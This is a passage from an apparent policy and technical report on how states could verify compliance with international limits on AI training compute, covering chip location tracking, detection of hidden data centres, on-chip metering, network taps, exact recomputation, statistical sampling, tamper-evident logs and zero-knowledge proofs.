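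The tool relies on a small program on the customer's machine. NVIDIA says the program sends measurements to a cloud service, which also checks the GPU's integrity cryptographically. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) adds that the tool uses communication delays to judge whether chips are where they should be. If that is right, the method is in large-scale practical use, but the number of chips covered doesn't show how accurate it is. A proper field test would compare the tool's results with the chips' known locations, including some locations that testers had tried to disguise.

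Nvidia also plans to keep inspecting customers' sites, though it has not disclosed any penalties for customers who refuse to comply, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. The evidence from these checks goes to an American company, so China would learn nothing from it about chips in the United States.

Congress is close to making such checks compulsory for exports. The Chip Security Act would require chipmakers to track advanced AI chips and tell the government if they suspect any have reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. On 3 December the last congressional leader whose approval was needed agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence act, according to Eastland's *US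 Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Congress has passed a defence act every year for half a century, but as of early December it had neither released the final text of this one nor voted on it.

The committee's version gave the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on exported chips, which could be a location check based on signal delay or "periodic on-site audits". Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that companies can move evidence if they know when inspectors are coming, and wants random or short-notice visits instead. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the objection is consistent with Scher and Thiergart's worry about what happens between inspections.

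The Semiconductor Industry Association, the chip companies' trade body, has attacked the bill from the other side, calling the required mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", as quoted by Townhall. Yet Nvidia privately told Bill Foster, a congressman behind the bill, that tracking was technically doable, according to an MIT Technology Review report summarised by Newsroom America. Both statements could be true, because a check that catches ordinary smugglers may be quite easy to build and still fail against a state.

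Location checks also miss rented capacity, as the UN Scientific Advisory Board warned. Some Chinese companies rent Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres. In November the Commerce Department began requiring licences for exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, partly to close this route. A verifier measuring China's computing capacity would have to count the chips rented abroad as well as those on Chinese soil.

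### Signs of an undeclared data centre

A chip missing from both the factory count and the registry still uses electricity and gives off heat. Koopmanschap and Barten consider how well outsiders could detect these signs from clusters of different sizes, measured in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would do the same work. Ten thousand H100-equivalents draw about 10 megawatts (MW).

Satellite images can reveal the cooling equipment of a site with 10,000 chips. The building needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor, but it gets rid of its heat through cooling towers or large water-cooled equipment. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones, so an array of towers beside a small building is suspicious. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same air-cooled equipment as a hospital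 or a supermarket. One with 100 chips fits into a 12-metre shipping container and has no distinctive features.

The evidence for a limit of about 10 MW is thin. It comes from a single program, written by the researcher Joshua Clymer, that classifies satellite images. The program recognised every facility above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four below that, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on this one analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

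Electricity records provide a separate check. A data centre draws a high, steady load day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run continuously. Researchers estimate that the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, with 70 per cent confidence, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Inspectors could investigate every site above 10 MW, but could hardly investigate every site above 0.1 MW. They would also need help from electricity companies, whose records would not show a site that generates its own power.

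Other methods have narrower uses. Aircraft take sharper pictures than satellites, but a state can close its airspace. Vibration sensors may confirm that machinery is running underground, but they must be placed nearby, so the verifier must already suspect the site. Outsiders cannot intercept the heaviest network traffic in a training run because it stays inside the building.

People can reveal what instruments miss. According to Senator Mark Warner's office, the Senate unanimously passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act in May 2026. The act would let people who report illegal chip exports receive between 10 and 30 per cent of the resulting fines. However, this method also becomes less effective as sites shrink, because smaller sites employ fewer people who might talk.

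Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can find most sites of 10,000 chips or more if nobody is trying to hide them, and that smaller sites are much harder to find. If a state does try to hide its sites, they cannot rule out hidden sites of between 10,000 and 100,000 chips, though they think one with 100,000 would be difficult to conceal.

### How large a hidden site must be to matter

To judge whether a site of that size is dangerous, a verifier can convert its chips into training capacity:

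*C* = *N* × *F* × *U* × *T*

where *N* is the number of chips, *F* is the peak speed of each in FLOP per second, *U* is utilisation (the share of peak speed that the run achieves) and *T* is its length in seconds. An H100 has a peak speed of about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second for the kind of arithmetic commonly used in training. With 10,000 such chips, 40 per cent utilisation and 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, the total is about 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

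Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed would ban training above a fixed amount of computation. Two set the limit at 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, one at 10<sup>25</sup> and one at 10<sup>24</sup>. At 40 per cent utilisation, hidden sites of different sizes compare as follows:

| Hidden chips (H100-equivalents) | Power | FLOP in 90 days | Time to reach 10<sup>25</sup> | Time to reach 10<sup>27</sup> | Detection from outside |
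|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 8 years | 790 years | No distinctive sign |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 290 days | 79 years | Resembles many ordinary buildings |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 29 days | 8 years | Likely, unless concealed |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 3 days | 290 days | Likely, and difficult to conceal |

Whether a search from outside is enough depends on the computation limit an agreement sets. To exceed 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP within 90 days, a state would need about 320,000 hidden chips drawing about 320 MW, which would be very hard to conceal in one place. To exceed 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in the same time, it would need only about 3,200 chips, fewer than satellites can reliably find, and to exceed 10<sup>24</sup> it would need about 320. As algorithms improve, developers can do more with less computation,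 so an agreement would have to lower its limit to cover the same dangers, which would make the search harder.

Each number in the formula is uncertain, and the errors multiply. If the count of 10,000 chips could be wrong by 20 per cent and utilisation could be between 30 and 50 per cent, the 90-day total ranges from 1.9 to 4.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The range would be much wider if the verifier did not know how long the chips had been running.

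A state could also divide a run among several sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that groups of around 5,000 chips might together carry out a large training run, so inspectors may have to supervise even fairly small data centres. The total number of chips missing from the inventory is then a better guide to how much hidden training is possible. If all of the roughly 1 million unaccounted-for chips were as fast as an H100 and worked together, they could perform about 3 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in 90 days, three times the highest proposed limit. This is an upper bound, since many of those chips probably belong to small companies that have no plans for hidden training.

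Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if every new chip went straight into supervised facilities, inspectors would have to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement began. Until an agreement begins, the stock to be searched for keeps growing. Huawei's reported shipments alone come to about 95,000 chips a month.

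## Checking what known chips are computing

A developer can still break an agreement using chips that inspectors have found and registered, because an inspector walking through a data centre cannot see whether the chips are doing permitted or prohibited work. In 90 days, 100,000 H100s could perform roughly 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, which might be used for one large training run, 300 runs of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP each, or no training at all.

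In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) say the verifier must confirm both that the prover's declared work happened as described and followed the rules, and that the prover did no undeclared work, whether on known chips or at hidden sites.

Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that computing power is finite, so the more of its known chips' work a prover can account for, the less capacity remains for anything else. If the prover accounts for 95 per cent of the time of its 100,000 chips, the other 5 per cent could supply about 1.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 90 days, enough to break a limit of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP but far short of 10<sup>27</sup>.

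### Clues from power and traffic

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 ways of governing AI through its hardware. Some use signals that a data centre gives off anyway, such as power use, network traffic and chip activity. Programs that analyse these signals have identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten kinds of model. But the data centres were cooperative, and Ansari found no systematic test against an operator that disguised its work.

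A program that identifies training runs with 95 per cent accuracy can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 100 of 10,000 jobs are training runs, and the program misclassifies 5 per cent of each kind. It will flag 95 training runs and 495 other jobs, so about five in six alarms will be false.

Later work uses finer measurements. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes a test for undeclared training based on a building's total power draw. A training run repeats the same steps, so its power use rises and falls in a steady rhythm, about once a second in the paper's example. The paper assumes that ordinary use of a model has no such rhythm. However, equipment between the chips and the meter can smooth out the rhythm.

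*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) measures the current supplied to the chip itself. Its recordings, from an Nvidia H200, include training hidden among ordinary customer requests, the case a verifier would most want to catch.

Power readings can give a verifier reason to look more closely, but the verifier needs evidence about the computation to learn which model the chips were training and how large the run was.

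### Building the check into the chip

A trustworthy meter inside each chip could count the operations it performs, so the verifier would no longer have to estimate utilisation.

The H100 already counts its operations, its memory accesses and the data it exchanges with other chips. Ansari considers these counters the cheapest basis for a meter but also the weakest. Nvidia designed them to help engineers find faults, and the chip's low-level software can access them.

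The researcher James Petrie has proposed a sturdier meter, made of thousands of tiny security circuits spread across the chip. Each circuit holds an allowance that shrinks as the chip works. To renew it, the circuit generates a random number, and a regulator issues a signed licence for that number. The circuit checks the signature against a built-in key. If the allowance runs out, the circuit shuts down the part of the chip it controls, and the chip stops working properly.

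Petrie's design uses about 40,000 transistors per circuit. Ten thousand circuits would need 400 million transistors, or 0.5 per cent of the H100's 80 billion. Ansari suspects that each circuit would need more than 40,000 once designers add protection against physical attacks.

Petrie and three colleagues went further in April 2025, proposing flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) in a report commissioned by ARIA, a British government research agency. Ansari describes the design in some detail. A second processor, called the "guarantee processor", sits beside the AI chip in a sealed enclosure, and all instructions and data entering or leaving the AI chip pass through this processor. It can count FLOP without counting the same work twice, record which data a developer used for training, and produce evidence that the developer did not perform some forbidden operation. If someone breaks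 into the enclosure, the device erases its secret keys and can permanently disable the chip.

FlexHEG could also block prohibited work. The chips might need an operating licence approved by all or most of a group of governments before they could carry out certain training. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse favour this kind of prevention. But if every government had to approve, any one of them could halt a rival's AI work by refusing. Petrie and his colleagues doubt that fully automatic checking on the device would be feasible, partly because states would see it as a violation of their sovereignty.

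The engineering is also uncertain. All the protection depends on one processor, and nobody has published an estimate of how much that processor would slow the AI chip. Petrie and his colleagues are confident that some version would work, but they expect early versions to be less secure and to support simpler rules.

### What a chip can prove about itself

A meter shows how much work a chip did, but not whether 10,000 chips worked on one model or on 30. To determine that, the verifier needs to know what program the chips were running, and attestation can provide part of this information.

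Nvidia builds secret keys into the H100 during manufacture. When the chip starts, it checks that its low-level software has a valid signature. It then produces a signed report, which a protected part of the server's main processor verifies. In principle, a developer could use such reports to prove that it ran a particular safety test, or that its training stayed below a limit, without revealing the model.

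Ansari reports that this protection did not extend to jobs spread over several GPUs, so it would not cover any frontier training run. This comes from the 2025 FlexHEG report, which also says Nvidia had suggested it would fix the problem in its next generation of chips, so newer chips may not have this limit.

A more lasting difficulty is that attestation requires trust in the manufacturer (*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, 2026). China would have to believe a signature from an American company's chip, and the United States would have to believe one from Huawei's. Neither could settle its doubts by examining the chip because, as Harack and colleagues explain, nobody can check the entire structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it.

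Ansari therefore thinks governments should aim to make tampering detectable rather than impossible. A state with a specialised laboratory might defeat the protection on one chip, but doing the same to thousands would cost far too much. The greater danger is a weakness inserted during design or manufacture, because every chip from that production run would share it.

A verifier could also ask for proof of training, which would tie the chips' work to a particular model. In a scheme by the researcher Yonadav Shavit, which Ansari summarises, each chip regularly saves a snapshot of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The verifier receives a short fingerprint of every snapshot. Later it picks a stretch of the run, obtains the snapshots at either end, and repeats the training between them to check whether the first leads to the second. If a 90-day run saved a snapshot every hour,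 it would contain 2,160 such stretches, and repeating one would take about a two-thousandth of the original run's computation.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) applies the same idea to fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. Its method splits the run into blocks that a customer can check separately, in a protected part of a processor. Shavit leaves provably secure and efficient methods for frontier training to future work.

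### Watching the cables instead

In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, advises researchers to give up on AI chips that two rival states can both trust. Cankaya cites nuclear arms control, where researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust and succeeded only with extremely simple devices.

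Cankaya's alternative, still a working draft, leaves the AI chips as they are and adds equipment around them. The prover groups its chips into sealed units of a few hundred, which can exchange data with the outside only through monitored cables. Guards, cameras and sensors protect the units. Suppose a customer sends a question to a model running in one of them. The system would record and check the work as follows:

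1. The question enters and the answer leaves through a network tap, a device that copies passing traffic.
2. The tap converts the traffic into cryptographic commitments, short fingerprints that would expose any later change, and sends them to both sides. The verifier never receives the traffic itself.
3. The prover calculates the same fingerprints from its own copy of the traffic, to make sure that the tap is not leaking anything else.
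4. The prover stores the traffic, together with a list of what each part of it was.
5. Later, the verifier picks some fingerprints at random and sends its choice along a one-way cable to an isolated room in the prover's data centre.
6. The prover supplies the matching traffic, the model and the settings it used.
7. At least three separate computers, trusted respectively by the prover, the verifier and a third party, check the traffic against the fingerprints. They run the computation again and test whether it complied with the rules.
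8. If the computers agree, a short result goes to both sides. When nothing is wrong, it may consist only of the fingerprints that the verifier chose.

If the prover cannot produce traffic that matches a fingerprint, it fails the check. If the repeated computation gives a different answer, the prover may have lied or something may have broken, so the two sides investigate. They also investigate if the computers' results differ from each other, and in that case no result leaves the room.

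The computers each side trusts can be small and simple because they do not have to run the AI model. They can send the inputs to a fast, untrusted AI chip and withhold the answer the prover claimed. A rigged chip then has no answer to copy, so it can pass the check only by doing the calculation correctly.

Both sides record when each fingerprint arrives, so a successful check also shows when the work took place. Dated training records could therefore show whether a rival has paused or is still racing, which occasional measurements of its capability may not reveal.

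Harack and colleagues describe a similar scheme, but they would send the traffic to a neutral data centre that both sides build and guard. Cankaya prefers to keep the traffic in the prover's own building, so that no secrets leave it, even encrypted. This requires a secure room at every site, and each room is another place where the prover's secrets might leak.

Network taps are ordinary equipment. The German stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse uses 60 devices in Frankfurt to copy and time-stamp trading traffic. But taps used to verify a rival's AI development would have to be trustworthy even if a hostile government built them or owns the building they are in.

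Training a model is harder to monitor this way than using it to answer questions. A large training run may use a whole cluster, and the most revealing data moves between the chips without leaving the building. The verifier must either draw its boundary around the entire cluster or tap the much faster internal cables. Amodo Design, an engineering company, is testing whether simple optical taps can work at those speeds.

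*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a tap for the cables that connect a data centre to the outside. The tap would make it difficult to get the results of secret work out of the data centre, though it would not directly stop the work.

Cankaya also suggests an optional check on the chips' memory. The verifier fills all the spare memory with random data and then asks for pieces of it at unpredictable moments. If the prover has used that space for something else, it must fetch the data from another machine. That takes one or two millionths of a second, compared with about a tenth of a millionth from the server's own memory. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a verifier can measure this difference reliably over a data centre's network.

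### Running the same computation twice

The check depends on a repeated calculation giving the same answer. AI chips often give slightly different answers because they round numbers and do not always add them in the same order. For example, a computer that keeps only three significant figures rounds 1,004 to 1,000, so adding 4 to 1,000 twice still gives 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

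*Hawkeye* (Badash, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) explains that an honest computation may not match exactly when an auditor repeats it on different hardware. The method in *Trusting What You Cannot See* therefore accepts small numerical differences. That tolerance could be dangerous between rival states, because a prover could hide information in the differences or blame a false record on rounding.

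Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, tested whether a verifier needs any tolerance. Cankaya ran several families of language models on rented Nvidia chips with standard, unmodified software, and held constant the type of chip, the software, the model's number format, the way the chips shared the work and the batch size (the number of requests processed together).

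Repeated runs then matched to the last bit, even on different cards of the same type from different cloud companies. The exceptions were certain compressed models whose software added numbers in whatever order the parallel calculations finished. For one of these models, a different software routine removed the problem.

Of the conditions Cankaya held constant, only batch size normally changes while a model answers questions, so the prover would have to log one extra whole number, the batch size, at each step. The content of the other requests in the batch made no difference.

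Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates, on an ordinary processor, how Nvidia's chips round numbers. A language model consists largely of two kinds of block, called attention and feed-forward. On Qwen3-4B, a small model, the program reproduced every value compared in the feed-forward block, for four types of Nvidia chip. It also reproduced all 71 million values compared in the attention block, for an input of 4,000 tokens (word fragments). A verifier could therefore check a computation without owning the kind of chip that performed it.

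Exact matching also exposes some kinds of cheating. If the prover secretly adds requests to a batch, the rounding in the declared answers usually changes, but some batch sizes gave identical results, particularly when the model was reading long inputs.

The experiments covered only inference, the use of a finished model, and only Nvidia chips. The lack of training tests is a serious gap, since an agreement to slow the race would probably concern training above all. Some training software adds numbers in an unpredictable order, though Cankaya notes that frontier developers already prefer predictable alternatives. Checking inference can still help expose hidden training indirectly, because if the declared answers account for nearly all the chips' time, little is left for anything else. Cankaya also designed the system that relies on these results, so independent replication would be useful.

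### How many records to check

Repeating everything would take about as much computing as the prover used, so the verifier checks a sample, as inspectors do with registered chips. If a share *p* of the records is false and the verifier checks *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If 1 per cent of the records are false and the verifier draws 300, the chance is 1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 95 per cent. Cankaya's calculations for other samples show how much harder it is to catch rarer cheating:

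| Records checked | Chance of detection if 1% are false | Chance of detection if 0.1% are false |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | more than 99.9% | 63% |
| 3,000 | almost 100% | 95% |

The required sample size hardly depends on the total number of records, provided that the total is much larger than the sample, so checking takes little computing power. Cankaya estimates that about three server processors could rerun 3,200 typical requests to a large model each day. Imitating the rounding exactly would take at least ten times as many, but 30 processors would still be a tiny addition to a large data centre.

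However, the same percentage of a larger fleet can do more hidden work. One per cent of 100,000 H100s is 1,000 chips, which could perform about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in 90 days. In a country with a million H100s, 1 per cent is 10,000 chips, which could perform about 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in the same time. If each record covers the same amount of chip time, the verifier would have to check about 3,000 records there, instead of 300, to be as sure of catching 1,000 misused chips.

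Records also do not always cover equal amounts of work. Suppose a data centre logs a million jobs, and one of them is a secret training run that used a tenth of all the chip time. A random sample of 300 jobs would include that run in only about one in 3,300 audits. If the verifier instead picks 300 random moments of chip time and checks what the chip was doing at each, at least one of them will almost certainly fall within the run. Cankaya's system avoids much of this problem by dividing the work into very small pieces.

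The most important assumption is that the records are complete. A job that left no record cannot appear in the sample, so checking 300 records, or even all of them, would not reveal it. Cankaya assumes that the sealed units connect to the outside only through a tap. The 95 per cent figure is only as reliable as the guards, inspections and sensors that make this true, and it does not cover chips in a building that inspectors have not found.

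The formula also requires that the prover cannot predict the sample or change a record afterwards, and that every check of a false record detects it. If checks detected only half of the false records they examined, the chance of catching the prover with 300 records would fall from 95 to 78 per cent. A prover that had falsified 1 per cent of its records would have only a 5 per cent chance of passing 300 checks, but this does not mean that a prover that passes is 95 per cent likely to be honest.

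Technical errors can also make an honest prover look like a cheat. If one honest record in 1,000 fails because of such errors, an honest prover has a 26 per cent chance of failing at least one of 300 checks. Treating every failure as cheating would soon wreck the agreement, but a verifier that accepted every excuse would deter nobody. Cankaya wants the two sides to measure the ordinary error rate beforehand and agree on how they will investigate failures.

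### When these methods could be ready

Three studies have compared how close these methods are to use. One of them, by Ansari, rates 20 mechanisms on a four-step scale from deployable to speculative. Cloud companies' usage records, power monitoring and physical inspections are ready now. On-chip metering, proof of training and hardware off-switches still need research, and Ansari points out that a treaty would need these most.

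In a July 2025 report, Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle check an agreement by itself. One uses security features in the chips. Two use added devices, with one relying on network taps and the other on sensors that measure quantities such as power. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues think a determined state could probably get around the three technical layers until researchers solve a long list of problems.

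Harack and colleagues, also writing in July 2025, conclude that states cannot yet verify compliance with rules about what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. Elsewhere they estimate that this would take "a few years".

| Study | Ready or nearly ready | Not ready | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues | Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Chip features, network taps and sensors that can resist a state | Depends on solving the listed problems |
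| Harack and colleagues | Attestation on some leading chips | Verification of data-centre computing at full scale | Perhaps several months for added devices; several years for new chip features |
| Ansari | Usage records, power monitoring and inspections | On-chip metering, proof of training and off-switches | 18 months to 4 years to develop, then 4 years to spread |

Ansari's figures for chip features add up to five and a half to eight years. If work had begun when the paper appeared in April 2026, the features would be widespread between late 2031 and 2034. Scher and Thiergart's 2024 estimate was shorter, at a minimum of about three years in all.

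The size of that gap depends largely on how fast the stock of chips grows. If the stock doubled every year, half of it would always be less than a year old, so a new design could spread quickly. The older half would still need another form of monitoring.

Harack and colleagues' estimate of several months for added devices covers only the time to design, build and install equipment such as taps. They leave open how long a full system would take and what it would cost. Cankaya wants a system that states could deploy in weeks or months, but this is a design requirement, not a forecast. Baker and colleagues warn that the strongest kinds of network tap would need redesigned hardware next to the chips, which would make deployment slower and remove much of the advantage of using added devices.

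Researchers disagree about how soon governments could rely on attestation. Harack and colleagues think the features already in leading chips could allow it to start quickly for an important part of the world's AI computing. Ansari says these features need more research before governments could rely on them against a hostile state, and Baker and colleagues think some insecure chips may have to be replaced. The first view is reasonable for companies that mostly want to cooperate. The more cautious view is safer between the United States and China, because each side would have the motive and the means to attack the chips.

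There is less evidence about cost. Cankaya expects governments and companies to accept added equipment only if it costs less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent. For 100,000 chips at an assumed $40,000 each, those ceilings would be $400 million and $40 million. Nobody knows whether a complete system could meet these targets. The finding that Petrie's circuits would take up less than 1 per cent of a chip is a poor guide to the cost of designing them, testing them and persuading manufacturers to use them.

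The studies are also not fully independent. Miles Brundage co-wrote both 2025 reports, and Mauricio Baker gave feedback on Cankaya's draft. Ansari's timetable comes from earlier work led by Onni Aarne, who co-wrote the Oxford report and the FlexHEG proposal. Their agreement that the technical methods are unfinished is therefore weaker evidence than the same agreement among three independent studies would be.

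By late 2026 researchers had built several of the parts. Cankaya's program for repeating calculations works on a small model, and Amodo Design has run early tests of the memory check. Two other researchers, Hausenloy and Li, made an AI inspector that uses power and activity data to judge whether a chip was training a model or using one. No one had yet built Cankaya's complete system. It most needs a test in which a skilled team tries to run a large amount of undeclared work on monitored chips and get the results out.

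Until the technical methods pass such tests, Baker and colleagues regard methods that rely on people as the most readily available. A whistleblower can report a secret training run without new equipment, but a state may prevent this by telling only a few loyal staff about the run.

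## Tamper-evident records, blockchains and cryptographic proofs

An auditor who samples last month's training records needs to know that nobody has rewritten them since. Blockchains became famous for solving this problem. The first version of Tan's paper on the suicide region, from December 2025, named hardware-level verification or "blockchain-based monitoring" as a way to turn imperfect information into perfect information. The retitled revision, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026), no longer lists blockchains. Its three ways to show rivals each other's progress are hardware-level monitoring of compute, compulsory safety audits by independent third parties, and interpretability requirements, which concern how well people can understand a model's inner workings.

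Dropping the blockchain was an improvement. A blockchain can protect a measurement from later changes, but it doesn't take the measurement, and rivals could get the same protection from something much simpler.

### A daily training log

*It Takes Two* (Zhao, Chen and Zhou, 2024) describes a blockchain as a growing list of blocks, with copies on many computers. Each block holds its contents, a fingerprint of the previous block, and a certificate that gave the block's maker the right to add it. The fingerprint comes from a hash function, a calculation that turns a file of any length into a short number. SHA-256, a common one, always produces 256 binary digits, and changing one comma in the file changes about half of them.

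Two states could chain together a log of AI training in the same way:

1. At the end of each day, the prover writes down what its chips did, adds a long random number and stores the file privately.
2. It calculates one fingerprint from that file and yesterday's fingerprint together.
3. It signs the new fingerprint and sends it to the verifier, who adds the time, signs it as well and returns a copy.
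4. Months later, the verifier picks some days at random. The prover produces those files, in a secure room if they are secret, and the verifier recalculates their fingerprints.

The fingerprint in step 3 is a cryptographic commitment, because it ties the prover to the file without revealing the file's contents. The random number prevents guessing. Without it, a verifier who suspected that the file contained only the word "paused" could fingerprint that word and check whether the fingerprints matched.

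A toy version shows what happens if the prover alters an old entry. Let each day's log be a single number, the thousands of chip-hours spent on training. To get the fingerprint, multiply yesterday's fingerprint by seven, add today's entry and keep the last three digits. Suppose the prover later changes Monday's entry from 240 to 200:

| Day | Original entry | Original fingerprint | Entry after the change | Fingerprint after the change |
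|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 240 | 240 | 200 | 200 |
| Tuesday | 310 | 990 | 310 | 710 |
| Wednesday | 280 | 210 | 280 | 250 |

None of the new fingerprints matches the verifier's signed copies, so even a verifier who had kept only Wednesday's would notice. In that case, though, the prover could easily beat the toy rule by changing Tuesday's entry to 590, which would bring Tuesday's fingerprint back to 990 and make Wednesday's match again. With SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find such a repair. Even a prover that prepared the log in advance, searching for two versions with the same fingerprint, would need about 2<sup>128</sup> attempts. With 100,000 chips each making ten billion attempts a second, that would take about 10<sup>16</sup> years.

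A day's log may cover a million jobs, and the prover will not want to reveal them all to prove what one of them was. It can fingerprint each job, combine the fingerprints in pairs, and keep combining the results in pairs until a single fingerprint remains for the day. This is a Merkle tree, which *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* lists among the basic tools for committing to large amounts of AI data. To prove one job out of about a million, the prover reveals that job and 20 fingerprints from the tree, totaling 640 bytes.

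### Two signatures are enough

A public blockchain lets strangers agree on one version of a list even though anyone may join and some may cheat, so participants must earn the right to add blocks, for instance by using computing power or putting money at stake. The United States and China already know each other's identity, so they need only an append-only log, which allows new entries but no changes to old ones, with both signatures on every entry. If China later produced a different log for Monday, the United States could show the fingerprint (a cryptographic hash) of the original that China had signed. If the United States invented a fingerprint, it would lack China's signature.

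A log with two signatories can still fail if one refuses to sign and each blames the other. A few neutral witnesses could settle the dispute by holding copies and recording who sent what and when. Posting each day's fingerprint of the log on a public blockchain would serve the same purpose and add little else.

Neither kind of log shows that an entry was true or complete when the prover made it. If a state secretly trains a model and records "paused", the false entry still gets a valid fingerprint. Ammann and Dalrymple, in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, compare the AI market to the used-car market before the odometer, when sellers could not prove how far a car had travelled. A tamper-evident list of odometer readings would stop a seller from lowering last year's figure, but not from disconnecting the odometer. Ammann and Dalrymple want the measurement to begin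 in the chip, because otherwise there are many easy ways to interfere with it. Network taps could instead take the measurement from the cables.

The log makes lying harder in one respect, because the prover has to commit to an account each day, before it knows what an inspector, a satellite or a defector will reveal, and cannot later change it to fit.

### Tying the record to the training run

A stronger record would let the verifier check that the logged training produced a given model. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), like Shavit's later scheme, has the verifier repeat the training between saved snapshots. The paper defines dishonest spoofing as any way to produce a proof with less computation than the honest prover used. A cheat might invent a training history that passes the checks, or give a valid proof for a similar model that performs about as well.

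A state under an AI agreement would more often want to misdescribe how it trained a model than to falsely claim that it trained one. Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) addresses this case by requiring the prover to report the original training transcript, which consists of the snapshots, the data and the settings. One safeguard is to make the prover commit to its data and settings before training starts, when there is no finished model from which to work backwards to a false history. But this does not obviously work for some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts and nobody knows the data in advance. A daily log would at least commit the prover to each day's data by that evening.

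*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) combines two kinds of check. The verifier reruns a few segments of training and accepts a segment if the result is close to the reported one, relative to how far the weights moved during that segment. The verifier also runs tests that need little computation on every segment, such as looking for odd jumps in the model's error rate or in the size of the weight changes. Together, these checks addressed every attack on proof-of-learning published by then.

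That does not rule out new attacks. According to Zhao and colleagues, Fang and colleagues found in 2023 that checking ordinary training efficiently and securely depends on hard open problems in deep learning theory. Rival states face a more immediate obstacle, because the verifier in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* receives the whole transcript, including the weights and the data. The paper leaves a confidential version to later work.

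### Proving a computation without revealing it

Zero-knowledge proofs would remove that obstacle by letting a prover show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the private inputs. The prover rewrites the calculation as equations between whole numbers, then shows that it knows values that satisfy all of them. Neural networks consist largely of long sums, and a method called sumcheck lets the verifier confirm a sum without adding it up.

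For example, suppose the prover claims that 2*x* + 3*y* + *xy* adds up to 11 over the four cases in which *x* and *y* are each 0 or 1.

1. The prover adds the cases *y* = 0 and *y* = 1 and sends the result, 5*x* + 3. The verifier puts in *x* = 0 and *x* = 1 and gets 3 + 8 = 11, as claimed.
2. The verifier picks a random number for *x*, say 4, which makes 5*x* + 3 equal to 23. The prover sends the original formula with *x* = 4, which is 7*y* + 8. The verifier puts in *y* = 0 and *y* = 1 and gets 8 + 15 = 23.
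3. The verifier picks a random *y*, say 5, which makes 7*y* + 8 equal to 43. It then works out the original formula once, at *x* = 4 and *y* = 5, and also gets 43.

A prover that claimed a total of 12 would have to send a false line in step 1, such as 6*x* + 3. Two different lines cross at most once, so at a random *x* the false line almost certainly gives the wrong value. The prover must then send another false line to match that value, and the last step reveals that the claim was false. Each extra round doubles the number of terms the method can handle, so a sum of a million terms takes about 20 rounds. A zero-knowledge version also disguises the numbers the prover sends.

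Producing such a proof takes far more computing resources than checking it, because the prover must account for every intermediate value in the computation. Proving one light fine-tuning step on a model with 7 billion parameters took about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, according to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*.

The time needed to prove inference has fallen quickly. *DiFR* (2025) repeated an estimate that a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model would take 18 days to prove, at 803 seconds per token. That estimate was too high even for zkLLM, the system it described, because zkLLM can cover a 2,048-token prompt in those 803 seconds. Newer systems also prove a whole generated answer at once. In November 2026, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* put zkLLM's proving time for a 7-billion-parameter model at 249 to 341 times that of the ordinary computation.

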